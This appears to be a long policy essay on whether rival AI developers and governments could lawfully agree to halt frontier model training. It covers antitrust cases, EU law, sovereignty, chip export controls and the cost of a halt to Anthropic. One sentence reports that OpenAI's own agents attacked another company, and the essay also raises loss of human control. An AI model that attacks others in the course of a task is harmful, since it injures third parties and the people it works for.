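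To win, the plaintiffs would have to prove three things.

To show an agreement, the plaintiffs rely entirely on public statements and press reports. They treat Amodei's essay as an offer and his rivals' replies as acceptance. But people can agree with an opinion without agreeing to act on it. Musk's "Dario is right" commits SpaceXAI to nothing, and Hassabis said the details still needed work. The plaintiffs' better evidence comes from Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, who confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. That shows contact, though the companies may have discussed only tests. The plaintiffs also argue that Amodei's request for a waiver shows the companies knew the legal risk. This is a harsh way to treat a question about what the law allows, and if courts accepted it, companies would avoid asking such questions.

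The plaintiffs would have to show that the agreement unreasonably restrained trade. If the court found a bare agreement to limit output, the per se rule would apply, and they would not have to prove harm to competition. Under the rule of reason, they would first have to show that the agreement substantially harmed competition. The companies could then point to its benefits for competition, and the plaintiffs could reply that less restrictive means would have achieved the same benefits.

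The plaintiffs would have to show that the agreement left subscribers with worse models than they would otherwise have had. Google released four Gemini 4 models that autumn, and Anthropic released new models too. OpenAI did pause in August, but after its own agents had attacked another company. The plaintiffs allege that coordination began in July with the employees' statement on pacing, so they can try to connect the August pause to that coordination. But nobody outside the companies knows when the next models would have appeared without an agreement.

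A recent ruling by another judge of the same court gives the AI subscribers some hope. On 14 November Judge Noël Wise let consumers proceed with a claim that Samsung, SK hynix and Micron had conspired to restrict the supply of a common type of memory chip, as reported in The Vanguard USA's *DRAM Antitrust Suit vs Samsung, SK hynix, Micron Moves Ahead*. The manufacturers said that companies in a concentrated market naturally watch each other like hawks, but Wise thought the allegations described something more like "hawks flying in formation". Those consumers pointed to simultaneous production cuts and a price that rose 171.8% in a year, whereas the AI subscribers have plenty of statements but much less evidence of a matching slowdown.

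The case against the developers has so far been about who belongs in it. SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the other companies and invoke arbitration, a private alternative to court. The plaintiffs opposed this on 27 October (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). Mathur-Ashton (2026) reported on 16 November, in *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*, that the judge had refused to let SpaceXAI separate itself. That decision doesn't settle whether the companies agreed to anything.

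Even if the plaintiffs lose, their suit may discourage a firmer pact, because the companies' lawyers now know that somebody will read every public statement about coordination as possible evidence. The developers also face legal pressure from the opposite direction. In November, four non-profit groups asked a California court to stop OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI from developing or deploying new models, according to *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building* in Tom's Guide. If that suit succeeded, the companies could halt together under a court order, without an agreement among themselves.

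### Safety cooperation and the car-emissions cartel

European competition law covers some conduct that would be hard to prove was an agreement under American law. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids agreements between companies, decisions by their associations, and "concerted practices" that restrict competition. Exchanging plans can be enough for a concerted practice if it leaves rivals less uncertain about what the others will do. Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) reports that European officials say they can act in cases involving pricing software without proving a formal agreement. AI developers that privately told one another their planned release dates could likewise be accused of a concerted practice.

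In July 2021 the European Commission applied Article 101 to companies that had worked together on a technology for reducing pollution. Engineers from Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group met regularly between 2009 and 2014 to discuss a system that sprays a urea solution called AdBlue into diesel exhaust to remove harmful nitrogen oxides. A car that uses more AdBlue can clean its exhaust better but needs a larger tank or more frequent refills.

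Volkswagen, BMW and Daimler agreed on the size of the tanks that hold exhaust-cleaning solution and on how far a car should travel between refills. They also shared estimates of how much solution their cars would use. Each could then be fairly sure that no rival would clean its exhaust much better than the law required. The European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing not to compete on exceeding the legal standard. Daimler paid nothing because it had revealed the cartel. The Commission did not accuse the companies of breaking the emissions limits in this case.

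The Commission also told the companies which parts of their cooperation were lawful. They could standardise the opening through which drivers add AdBlue, discuss quality standards for it, and jointly develop a software platform for dosing it, none of which stopped a company from building a cleaner car.

Competitors can lawfully agree on a minimum level of safety in many circumstances, but they can rarely agree on a maximum. AI developers could therefore probably adopt a common format for reporting incidents. They could probably also adopt a shared test for whether a model will help someone make a pathogen, as long as each company remains free to do more. An agreement that nobody will spend more than two weeks on such tests would probably be unlawful. The signatories of the White House Accord will have to keep this distinction in mind as they write their minimum standards.

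In 1969 the US Justice Department accused American carmakers of agreeing, among other things, to install new pollution controls only on a common date. They settled without admitting it. In 2019 the department investigated four carmakers that had accepted stricter emissions limits in a deal with California, and it closed the inquiry in 2020 without bringing a case. So even an agreement to pollute less may draw an investigation, particularly from an administration that dislikes its aim. A shared halt among AI developers differs somewhat from both cases. The carmakers in the 1969 case were accused of delaying a remedy for harm, whereas developers would be holding back the source of the harm. That difference matters a great deal morally but somewhat less legally, because developers compete mainly on capability.

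Article 101 contains an exception that might help. Companies can defend a restrictive agreement if it improves production or promotes technical progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts no more than is indispensable, and does not eliminate competition. In 1999 the Commission used an earlier version of this rule to approve an agreement among washing machine makers to stop making or importing the least efficient machines. Together, the companies had more than 90% of European sales. The Commission counted both customers' savings on electricity and the benefit to everyone from lower pollution.

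This is probably the most encouraging precedent for a halt, because the companies withdrew products for the public's benefit and the regulator accepted it. But they withdrew their worst machines and customers could still buy better ones, whereas a halt at the frontier would keep the most capable product off the market. The developers would have to persuade the Commission that no milder measure would work and that customers would share in the benefit. All the large American developers sell in Europe, so they would need to satisfy European law even if Congress exempted their agreement from US antitrust law.

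### Which routes would let rivals agree on timing

American developers have several ways to seek legal cover, but most of them protect talking and testing better than they protect a joint timetable.

| Route | What it would give | Could rivals agree on timing? |
|---|---|---|
| Business-review letter | The Justice Department's current intentions on one proposal | Only with a risk of other lawsuits |
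| Agency guidance | A general account of what officials would challenge | Probably not, unless it addressed pauses directly, and private suits would remain possible |
| Research-law notification | The rule of reason and lower damages for joint research | Probably not |
| Statutory exemption | Whatever immunity Congress chose to write | Yes, if it expressly covered delays |
| Agreement under the Defense Production Act | A defence for companies that follow a plan the President approves | Possibly, if the plan covered delays |
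| Government mandate | A legal duty to wait | They would not need to, because the government would set the timing |

To get a business-review letter, developers would describe their proposed agreement to the Justice Department. The department can reply that it does not presently intend to sue, that it would sue, or that it declines to say. Felstead thinks the third reply may be what deters developers from applying, since they would have drawn attention to their plan and learned nothing. A favourable letter states only a present intention, which can change with personnel. Trump nominated Adam Candeub in July to lead the Antitrust Division, as The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) notes. Customers and state governments could sue regardless of the letter.

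Guidance would apply to all companies, not just to those that asked. The Justice Department and the FTC had general guidelines on collaboration among competitors from 2000 until they withdrew them in December 2024. These included a safe zone for joint research when at least three other independent research efforts could serve as close substitutes. A pact among most frontier developers would leave too few rivals outside it to qualify, so new guidance would need a different test. The department announced guidance on AI on 3 December 2026, but STL.News' *DOJ AI Compliance Guidance Targets Corporate Risk* (2026) describes it as advice to prosecutors on judging a company's own compliance programme.

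The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) includes a November debate over whether safety cooperation fits within existing law or needs clearer agency guidance. Guidance could make a nervous company more willing to share test results. Judges might find it persuasive in a private suit, as Mondaq's analysis points out, but they would not have to follow it, and an agency can't create an exemption that Congress has not passed.

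Congress could create an exemption from antitrust law. The Law Reform Institute has drafted a bill that would exempt companies that exchange "information or assistance" to prevent, investigate or reduce a risk from a frontier model. The bill copies a 2015 law on sharing information about cyberattacks, and Felstead thinks it has considerable merit. It would settle most doubts about Amodei's safety conversations. But a promise to release nothing before June is not obviously information or assistance, so Congress would need to name delays expressly to cover developers that wanted to halt together. Felstead's proposed amendment to the research law would do that, and the amendment's time limit and review would answer part of Ferguson's objection.

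The Defense Production Act might let developers agree on timing without a new statute. Section 708 allows the President to consult companies and approve voluntary agreements that help provide for national defence, and it gives companies that follow them a defence against competition claims. Officials used it in 2020 to let medical suppliers coordinate during the pandemic. However, a President would have to believe that a halt served national defence, and in September Trump called the idea that AI would destroy humanity a hoax.

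A mandate is legally the safest route. If Congress passed Amodei's waiting period of 60 to 90 days, the law would require each developer to wait, and none would need to ask what its rivals had promised. But the companies would lose control of the timetable, and an agency could lengthen it against their wishes.

Official encouragement does not give companies the immunity from competition law that a legal mandate can. In the 1930s American oil companies bought up surplus petrol to support its price, and they later argued that federal officials had known and approved. The Supreme Court ruled in 1940 that this gave them no immunity, because Congress had set a procedure for approval and the companies had not followed it. The White House Accord, which has the President's signature but no legal force, commits six rivals to regular meetings on standards. If they agreed a release date at one of those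 meetings, his signature would not be a defence.

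## Sovereignty and the authority to stop a developer

Rival developers acting under a government order would avoid trouble with competition law, but no single government can issue such an order to the whole industry. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that governments regulate only within their borders, while the AI race is global. Governments also resent orders from outside. Sovereignty is a state's claim to final authority over its territory and to freedom from foreign direction, and officials can invoke it against almost any shared rule on AI. How serious this objection is depends on which part of sovereignty the rule would affect.

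### Four meanings of sovereignty

The political scientist Stephen Krasner distinguished four in *Sovereignty: Organized Hypocrisy* (1999):

- **International legal sovereignty** is recognition by other states, which allows a government to sign treaties and join international bodies.
- **Westphalian sovereignty** is the exclusion of outside authority from a country's own decisions.
- **Domestic sovereignty** is a government's authority within its borders and its ability to exercise effective control there.
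- **Interdependence sovereignty** is control over what crosses the border, such as goods, people, money and information.

A country can have some elements of sovereignty without the others. Somalia remained a recognised state throughout the 1990s although no government controlled it. Taiwan's government controls its territory, but most states do not recognise it.

Foreign inspectors in a data centre would affect Westphalian sovereignty, because an outsider would gain a right to enter and demand records. But a government that invites them uses its legal sovereignty to give up a little of its Westphalian sovereignty, as members of the European Union did when they accepted the authority of a European court. Krasner thought rulers had always made such exceptions when it suited them, which is why he wrote of hypocrisy. Sovereignty therefore permits inspection, but only with the host government's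 consent.

A treaty limit on training requires two kinds of sovereignty. A government needs legal recognition to sign the treaty and domestic control to comply with it. If officials cannot find a secret training run on their own territory, their country will break the treaty even if they meant to honour it.

Enforcing a ban on a foreign model depends on whether a government can keep the model out of the country. It can block a paid service fairly easily, but a model with open weights is a file that anyone can copy. Chinese developers are worried that Washington will restrict their open-weight models anyway, according to Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, and American policymakers have discussed doing so since the Chinese company Moonshot launched its Kimi K3 model in July.

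Chip export controls begin as border controls on what leaves the country. They become more intrusive when the exporting government decides which customers a foreign data centre may serve. The host country can then object that another government is regulating its companies.

### Where the chain from treaty to company breaks

A treaty binds companies only through each member's domestic law, and a government may never join. An American president, for example, needs the votes of two thirds of the senators present to ratify a treaty.

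A government may also agree to a rule and then not legislate, even if nobody opposes the rule. Britain's Labour Party promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce binding regulation for the few companies that build the most powerful models. LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) criticizes the party for not having put a bill before Parliament more than a year after it won the election, and blames competing priorities for the delay.

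American law gives no agency a general power to block a dangerous model. In a June 2026 essay, Amodei asked for an agency with that power, patterned on the Federal Aviation Administration. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the agency could stop a release or withdraw a model already in use.

Enforcement fails most dangerously when a government wants the forbidden capability for itself. The Soviet Union was one of three governments that took formal charge of the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, and it then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. This violation required no company to defy the state. A government that valued AI for cyberattacks could similarly halt commercial training while a military laboratory continued, or exempt a favoured contractor. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that governments' own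 operations already depend on the companies they regulate, and that governments sometimes also rely on these companies for investment and taxes.

### American and Chinese positions

On 19 November 2026, Trump told a summit of Pacific economies in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI and would not allow it (News, *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China*, 2026). In September he had written that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

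Yet his administration has opened a dialogue on AI with China, which both governments announced in September along with a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House called it a "Super Intelligence" dialogue and the Chinese State Council called it an "AI" one, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods of testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he also said Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI.

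A warning channel and an exchange of testing methods give foreigners no authority over American companies, so Trump can accept both without contradicting his rejection of inspectors and treaty limits. The military pledge is the closest the two leaders have come to a shared norm of restraint, but it doesn't cover training or release, and Bessent described no way to check compliance. Warning channels can lead to firmer agreements, though slowly. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963 but didn't limit their long-range missiles until 1972.

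Chinese statements are more supportive of international rules but no clearer about stopping a developer. In its *Global AI Governance Initiative* of October 2023, the Chinese government called for AI to remain under human control and for every country to have an equal right to develop it. It also objected to "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' progress and to "unilateral coercive measures", evidently a reference to American chip controls. In Shenzhen, Xi told Trump that their countries should work together to prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control, according to the state news agency Xinhua, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

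None of this commits a Chinese developer to wait, but it does suggest which terms the Chinese government would reject. A halt drafted by the United States and its partners alone would look like the work of an exclusive group, and one that locked in American companies' lead would violate the equal right to develop.

The Chinese government could stop a Chinese company. Its 2023 rules on generative AI let regulators suspend services offered to the public, although they exempt research that has not reached the public. Officials don't always need specific rules. In November 2020 they stopped the financial company Ant Group from listing its shares two days before trading was due to begin.

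### Bargaining abroad and at home

Even leaders who want an agreement need approval for it at home. Robert Putnam described this as a two-level game in *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988). At the international level, negotiators look for terms that both governments can accept. At the domestic level, each negotiator needs the approval of whoever can block the deal, such as a legislature, ministry, army or industry. Putnam called the set of agreements that would win this approval a country's win-set. Negotiators can succeed only if their countries' win-sets overlap.

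Suppose the United States and China are negotiating how many times a year each may inspect the other's data centres. The Senate will not ratify a treaty with fewer than six inspections, and the Chinese security services will not tolerate more than eight, so any number from six to eight would work. If a spying scandal leads senators to insist on ten, no deal is possible, although neither president has changed his mind.

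A small win-set can also be an advantage in bargaining. If the Senate insists on eight inspections, the American negotiator can truthfully say that it would reject seven, and the Chinese side must accept eight or leave without an agreement. Each government therefore has a reason to exaggerate its domestic difficulties. Putnam also distinguished deliberate cheating from "involuntary defection," in which a leader makes a promise in good faith and then cannot get it approved.

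The chip dispute of November 2026 shows how badly the two levels can conflict. On 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi, the US Commerce Department announced new limits on Chinese access to American chips in other countries. The department said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow of the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen that before. Bessent had complained about the Commerce Department's delays in restricting some chip exports. Trump had put off tougher limits because he didn't want to "insult China just before you get there", according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*.

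Beijing noticed the split in Trump's team. In The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero advises Chinese officials to negotiate with its friendlier members. But an agreement that depends on one friendly faction, or on the rapport between two men, may not last. Trump told Xi that they would never have a problem as long as both were in charge, but Trump has two years left in office.

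Foreign pressure can also help an agreement. Putnam's main example was the Bonn summit of 1978, where West Germany promised to stimulate its economy and the United States promised to let its oil prices rise to the world level. Some officials in each government already wanted the policy their government promised but had been unable to win the argument at home. The other side's demand gave them the support they needed. An American official who favours a halt could use a serious Chinese offer in the same way, but Beijing has made no such offer in public.

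### What the European Union could stop

The European Union has the clearest legal power over frontier models, including those of American and Chinese developers that sell in Europe. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can demand access to a general-purpose model (one that can perform a wide range of tasks) and evaluate it. Article 93 allows the Commission to ask a developer to reduce a serious risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

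The European Commission can take a model off the European market, but it probably cannot stop a company from training one. The EU AI Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, as well as all military and national security uses. A developer in California could therefore withdraw a model from Europe, keep using it internally and train its successor.

A ban on sales can push a manufacturer to halt production, as happened with the Boeing 737 MAX. After the aircraft's second crash, in March 2019, China grounded it two days before the American regulator did, and Europe one day before. Foreign regulators could not order Boeing to stop building planes, but airlines could not take delivery of planes they were not allowed to fly. In January 2020, with about 400 of the planes in storage, Boeing suspended production. A market ban would put less pressure on an AI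 developer, which could still use the banned model internally.

### The Manchester Compact

Britain wants to bring the others together. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, took office in July 2026 and will lead the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, in 2027. In September he said that Britain's ties with the EU, the United States and China made it an "honest broker" on AI, as reported by Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*. On 30 November he told a parliamentary committee that he wanted the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" at its summit on 27 and 28 November 2027. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* lists his four principles:

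1. Humans stay in control of AI systems and can identify problems and intervene.
2. Developers are open about risks and report incidents.
3. Independent experts assess how well companies manage those risks.
4. The public benefits from AI, for example through science and medicine.

Burnham based his warning on a letter from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes AISI's view that there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems. AISI also said it remained highly uncertain. Its assessment could easily support a case for halting, but the passages Burnham cited do not recommend a halt, and none of his four principles requires one. The first comes closest. If "intervene" included stopping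 a training run, and if the compact specified who could do it, governments would have a basis for a norm of halting. AISI expects to publish proposed technical standards before the G20 meets in Miami in December, and these may show whether Britain intends that.

The timetable is slow by the standards of the people calling for action. Amodei warned in September about the next six to twelve months, and the Manchester summit comes more than fourteen months after that warning. Burnham himself told the committee that the world could not wait for the summit.

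The G20 works by consensus, so Britain would need both the United States and China to agree to the compact, and G20 leaders' declarations have no legal force. Both countries were among the 28 governments that endorsed the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Summit*, but that text committed them only to identify risks and cooperate on research and policy. ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) contrasts Burnham's plan with Trump's dismissal of international guardrails. Adding provisions on halting to the compact would make Trump less likely to sign it.

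Burnham's government has spoken of a possible alternative, a regulatory "coalition of the willing", according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026). Such a group could agree on stricter terms, but few of the companies it needs to restrain have their headquarters in the countries most likely to join. Its members' main power would be to keep a model out of their own markets, as the EU already can. Britain would first need a law giving it that power. For now, Burnham has asked companies to be responsible and offered them AISI's help with testing.

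### The argument for keeping a lead

The most common reason for rejecting a long halt is that democracies must stay ahead of China. Amodei makes a moderate version of the argument, and it has four premises:

1. The first country to build much more capable AI will gain lasting power over the others.
2. An authoritarian government would use that power worse than a democratic one.
3. China would get there first if the democracies slowed down by more than their lead.
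4. No agreement would reliably make China slow down too.

The democracies can therefore slow down only by as much as their lead without falling behind, and they should try to lengthen that lead. This argument still leaves room for restraint, so it does not support Trump's rejection of all international limits.

The first premise holds only if the winning country can control what it builds. If AISI is right that nobody has shown that current methods will be adequate, the winner might get an AI it cannot direct, and its rivals would suffer too. Both governments therefore have an interest in avoiding a loss of control, and both say publicly that humans must stay in charge. But they could both fear losing control and still disagree about how likely it is. A government that trusts its own engineers more than its rival's might even conclude that the danger is a reason to hurry.

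Many people outside China will accept the second premise, but the group Washington has assembled is not made up only of democracies. On 15 November the United States and nine partners signed a declaration on protecting sensitive technology. Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting* lists Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, both monarchies, among the partners. A lead for an American company or president would also not automatically be a lead for democracy, since voters and courts might struggle to restrain whoever controlled such a system.

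The third premise depends on the size of the lead. A three-month halt is shorter than the lead by both Amodei's estimate and Zvi's larger one, so their disagreement matters only for a halt of six months or more. A six-week halt, the length of Anthropic's delay, would not give China the lead by either estimate unless developers elsewhere sped up a great deal in the meantime.

The lead also depends partly on American policy, because Chinese developers use American chips. Business Standard cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that chips rented in other countries could supply a quarter of China's AI computing by the end of 2026. If China's total capacity were doubling every year, losing that quarter would set it back by about five months. The effect on its models might be smaller, since companies could save their remaining chips for the most important runs.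 Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claims that DeepSeek, Moonshot and two other Chinese companies developed their latest models on advanced Nvidia chips that the United States bars from export to China. If he is right, the export controls have serious gaps, and better enforcement could lengthen the lead.

Some people treat export controls as a substitute for restraint because controls slow a foreign rival without restricting American developers. But a longer lead improves safety only if developers use it to slow down. If the lead grew from nine months to fourteen and American companies used the extra five to train stronger models, safety researchers would have gained no time. Amodei wants both tighter controls and slower development, but the Trump administration has so far adopted only the controls.

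Controls may also make the fourth premise true. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures after the November rule, and a government under economic attack is unlikely to welcome its rival's inspectors. Supporters can reply that pressure makes governments negotiate, since China has more reason to accept a joint halt if it expects to fall further behind without one. History gives the sceptics some support, because the Soviet Union agreed to limit its long-range missiles in 1972, when it had roughly caught up with the United States, and not in the early 1960s, when it was far behind. A government that is behind has good reason to see a freeze as permanent defeat, so the larger the democracies' lead, the harder it may be to persuade China to stop.

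### A developer that refuses and a country that hosts it

Suppose every American frontier developer stops training in March 2027, but a Chinese developer refuses to join them. It is training its next model on 20,000 rented Nvidia H100 chips in a Malaysian company's data centre in Malaysia.

The American government could not order the Chinese developer to stop, but it has some power over the chips. Under the November rule, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the centre will provide more than a set amount of computing power to a company headquartered in China. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that officials add up the computing power of linked data centres and that the rule also covers intermediaries that train models for such companies. The limit equals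 about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), so the Malaysian data centre is far above it.

A data centre that already served Chinese companies when the rule took effect on 19 November has 90 days to get a licence, so the Malaysian operator would need one by March. If it carried on without one, Washington could cut off its future supply of chips. Asianet Newsable's *US Tightens Restrictions On Remote Access To Advanced AI Computing Power* adds that the Commerce Department will consider import restrictions against countries that tolerate evasion. These are serious threats to a company that wants to grow, but no American official can enter the building and switch off the machines, so an operator content with its existing chips could let the run finish.

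Malaysia could switch off a developer's chips in a data centre on its territory. It plans to make data centres disclose their chip imports and power use, which would help officials find a large training run, but they would still need a legal ground for ending it. Malaysian law might not treat another country's voluntary halt as a reason to cut off a paying customer, so Parliament might have to pass a law first.

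Malaysia might also take the developer's side. In 1982 Ronald Reagan tried to stop European companies from using American technology to supply a Soviet gas pipeline. Britain and France, both close allies, ordered companies on their territory to fulfil their contracts, and Reagan lifted the ban that November. A host that depends on the next generation of American chips would find it harder to do the same. Friendship with Washington doesn't exempt a host from the rule either. Singapore and the United Arab Emirates signed the technology declaration on 15 November, and the next day the United States announced new licence requirements for chips going to both, although Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes an exception for approved entities in the Emirates.

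China could lawfully order its developer to stop, even though the computers are abroad, because states may regulate their companies' conduct in other countries. The United Nations Security Council could in principle bind both China and Malaysia, but either China or the United States could veto such a resolution.

| Who | Whom or what it could lawfully stop | What it could not do |
|---|---|---|
| United States | American developers, if Congress passed a law; unlicensed shipments of controlled chips | Order the Chinese developer or the Malaysian operator to end the run |
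| Malaysia | The data centre, if its law gives a ground | Stop the developer from moving the work elsewhere |
| China | The Chinese developer, at home or abroad | Compel the American developers to keep to their halt |
| European Union | Sales of the finished model in Europe | Stop the training |
| American developers | Their own training | Stop anyone else's |

The Chinese developer could try to stay below the American limit. Running at 40% of their peak speed for three months, 750 H100s would perform about 2.3 × 10^24 operations. That is a little over half the amount used to train DeepSeek-R1, which came out in January 2025, so a developer that obeyed the limit would have trouble building a frontier model in one unlicensed data centre. It could use several unconnected data centres, but dividing a single training run among them would be slow and difficult.

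The developer could also move the training run home to China. If enough chips are already there, whether bought legally, smuggled in or made locally, only the Chinese government could lawfully stop the run, because the United States would have no licence to refuse and Malaysia would have no data centre to close.

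## Sharing the cost of holding back

The Chinese government would have little reason to order a Chinese developer to stop if Chinese companies bore most of the losses from a halt and American companies kept their lead. American companies would object just as strongly to a halt that let Chinese companies catch up. A coalition therefore has to decide who bears which losses, and its members first need some idea of how large those losses would be.

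### What a halt costs a developer

Anthropic's costs are the easiest to examine because it sold shares to the public in November 2026. The figures come from its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) and amendments, mostly as reported by journalists. They are more reliable than leaks or outside estimates, but they cover only one developer.

Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that on 10 November Anthropic disclosed $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing, of which $70.7 billion is due in the year to September 2027. The total is a poor guide to the cost of a short halt because the payments run until 2045. Other published totals start at $417 billion. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* explains that two of them, $518 billion and $807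 billion, rest on different disclosures and combine contracts with different terms.

Anthropic owes about $5.9 billion a month in the first year, and a halt would not cancel most of it. Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026) reports that Anthropic has to pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft even for capacity it doesn't use. Almost a quarter of the long-term total is less firm, because it depends on conditions such as financing or on rights to end the contract. Anthropic expects to pay SpaceXAI, a supplier that is also a competitor, about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity it has ordered arrives, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. It can end that deal on 90 days' notice from March, but until then a halt would leave it paying for chips it might not need.

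Those chips need not sit idle, though. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that at least $5.9 billion of Anthropic's $8.9 billion computing bill for the first half of 2026 went on training, research and internal use. A halt in pretraining would stop only some of that spending, which was about $1 billion a month. Anthropic also told investors that customers wanted more computing power than it had. It bought $5 billion of extra capacity at much higher short-term prices when demand exceeded its contracts. In the first months of a halt, Anthropic could use some of its training chips to serve customers and buy less extra capacity. The saving would shrink as new hardware arrived, and chips that suit training may not suit every customer's work.

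If a company halted alone, losing its lead could cost it much more than leaving its chips idle. Anthropic's revenue last quarter was about $17 billion, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing*, and TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions* reports that more than 80% of it came from models less than six months old. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, notes that many customers can use less or leave with little or no notice, so a rival with a better model could take them quickly.

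If every developer halted, customers would have nothing newer to move to. In September, ABC News quoted Amodei's claim that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up "relatively little strategic advantage". That claim is therefore much more plausible for a joint slowdown than for a solo one. Rosenbacke and colleagues warn that a company pausing alone could lose years of work and its place at the frontier without making the world any safer. A loss of years seems too high an estimate for a pause of a few months, unless automated research lets the leaders pull ahead permanently.

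In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi takes Anthropic to be telling investors that its core plan is to use AI to build better AI, and that it will lose to its rivals if that plan fails. If he is right, the speed limit Amodei wants would restrict the work his company's value depends on. Zvi also points out that Anthropic has about $131 billion on hand, so it could afford a short halt.

A long halt would hurt companies that never agreed to it. Broadcom, for example, has guaranteed part of the value of equipment that Anthropic is leasing, and could owe up to about $43 billion if Anthropic stopped paying, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments*. Anthropic can also cover some lease payments by issuing notes to Broadcom at 9% interest, but the rate rises to 13% if Anthropic misses revenue targets. A halt that cut Anthropic's sales could therefore make its borrowing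 more expensive.

### What it costs staff, users and other countries

Engineers who want to train models may leave a company that has halted training and join one that hasn't. A joint halt removes this reason to leave, at least for another member, but it also leaves specialists without their usual work. Some can move to safety or security, as Anthropic's have, though someone excellent at pretraining may be only average at finding flaws in a monitoring system.

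Users lose more from a joint halt than from a solo one, because if Anthropic stops alone, its customers can still buy another company's new model. OpenAI's *AI for human agency* predicts that AI will bring double-digit economic growth, affordable healthcare and rapid scientific advances. These forecasts come from a company that sells AI, but if they are even partly right, people would lose a great deal from a year's delay. The same document reports that OpenAI's typical power user uses seven times as much computing power as its typical user, which suggests that many people could get a good deal more out of the models they already have. Making better use of existing models would not, however, help a patient whose disease only a better model could cure.

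A halt would delay access to new models in countries that have no frontier developer, and those countries would not decide how long it lasts. One with very few doctors might gain more from a reliable diagnostic model than a country with many, and it has no AI company whose lead a halt could protect. The halt would also protect its people, since a pathogen or a runaway swarm of agents would not stop at its border. Its government could reasonably support a halt and still ask for something in return.

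### Olson and Zeckhauser's theory of alliances

Mancur Olson and Richard Zeckhauser's 1966 paper on NATO, *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, explained why the largest member of an alliance tends to pay more than its share. When the United States deterred a Soviet attack on Europe, it protected Belgium whether or not Belgium had paid, so Belgium had less reason to pay.

Suppose each unit of defence costs 1. When the allies have G units in total, one more is worth 10/G to a large country and 2/G to a small one. The large country keeps buying until another unit is worth only what it costs, which happens at 10 units. Another unit is then worth only 0.2 to the small country, so it buys none. The large country pays for everything but gets only five sixths of the benefit. The alliance also has too little defence. Another unit is worth 12/G to the two countries together, so they would do best with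 12 units.

Olson and Zeckhauser's remedy was for allies to share the cost of each additional unit. If the large country pays five sixths of that cost and the small country one sixth, both want exactly 12 units.

The NATO figures for 1964 broadly fitted the theory. The United States spent about 9% of its national product on defence and Luxembourg less than 2%. The pattern later weakened. Todd Sandler and John Forbes argued in 1980 that this was because NATO had come to rely more on conventional forces, which mainly protect the places where they are stationed and so give the countries that benefit more reason to pay for them.

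Part of the theory applies to AI. A leading developer has a large business to lose if a disaster turns the public against AI, and its restraint slows frontier development the most, so it might hold back somewhat even if the others did nothing. It will also hold back more when it gets a private benefit from doing so, as Anthropic did when it protected its own secrets during its delay.

But a leader that stops training lets its followers gain on it, whereas American tanks in Germany did not help Belgium overtake the United States. If each unit of restraint also moves customers worth 3 from the leader to its followers, the leader's cost per unit rises from 1 to 4, and it contributes 2.5 units instead of 10. Another unit would then be worth 0.8 to a small follower and cost it 1, so the follower would still contribute nothing, and the leader would achieve very little despite contributing the most.

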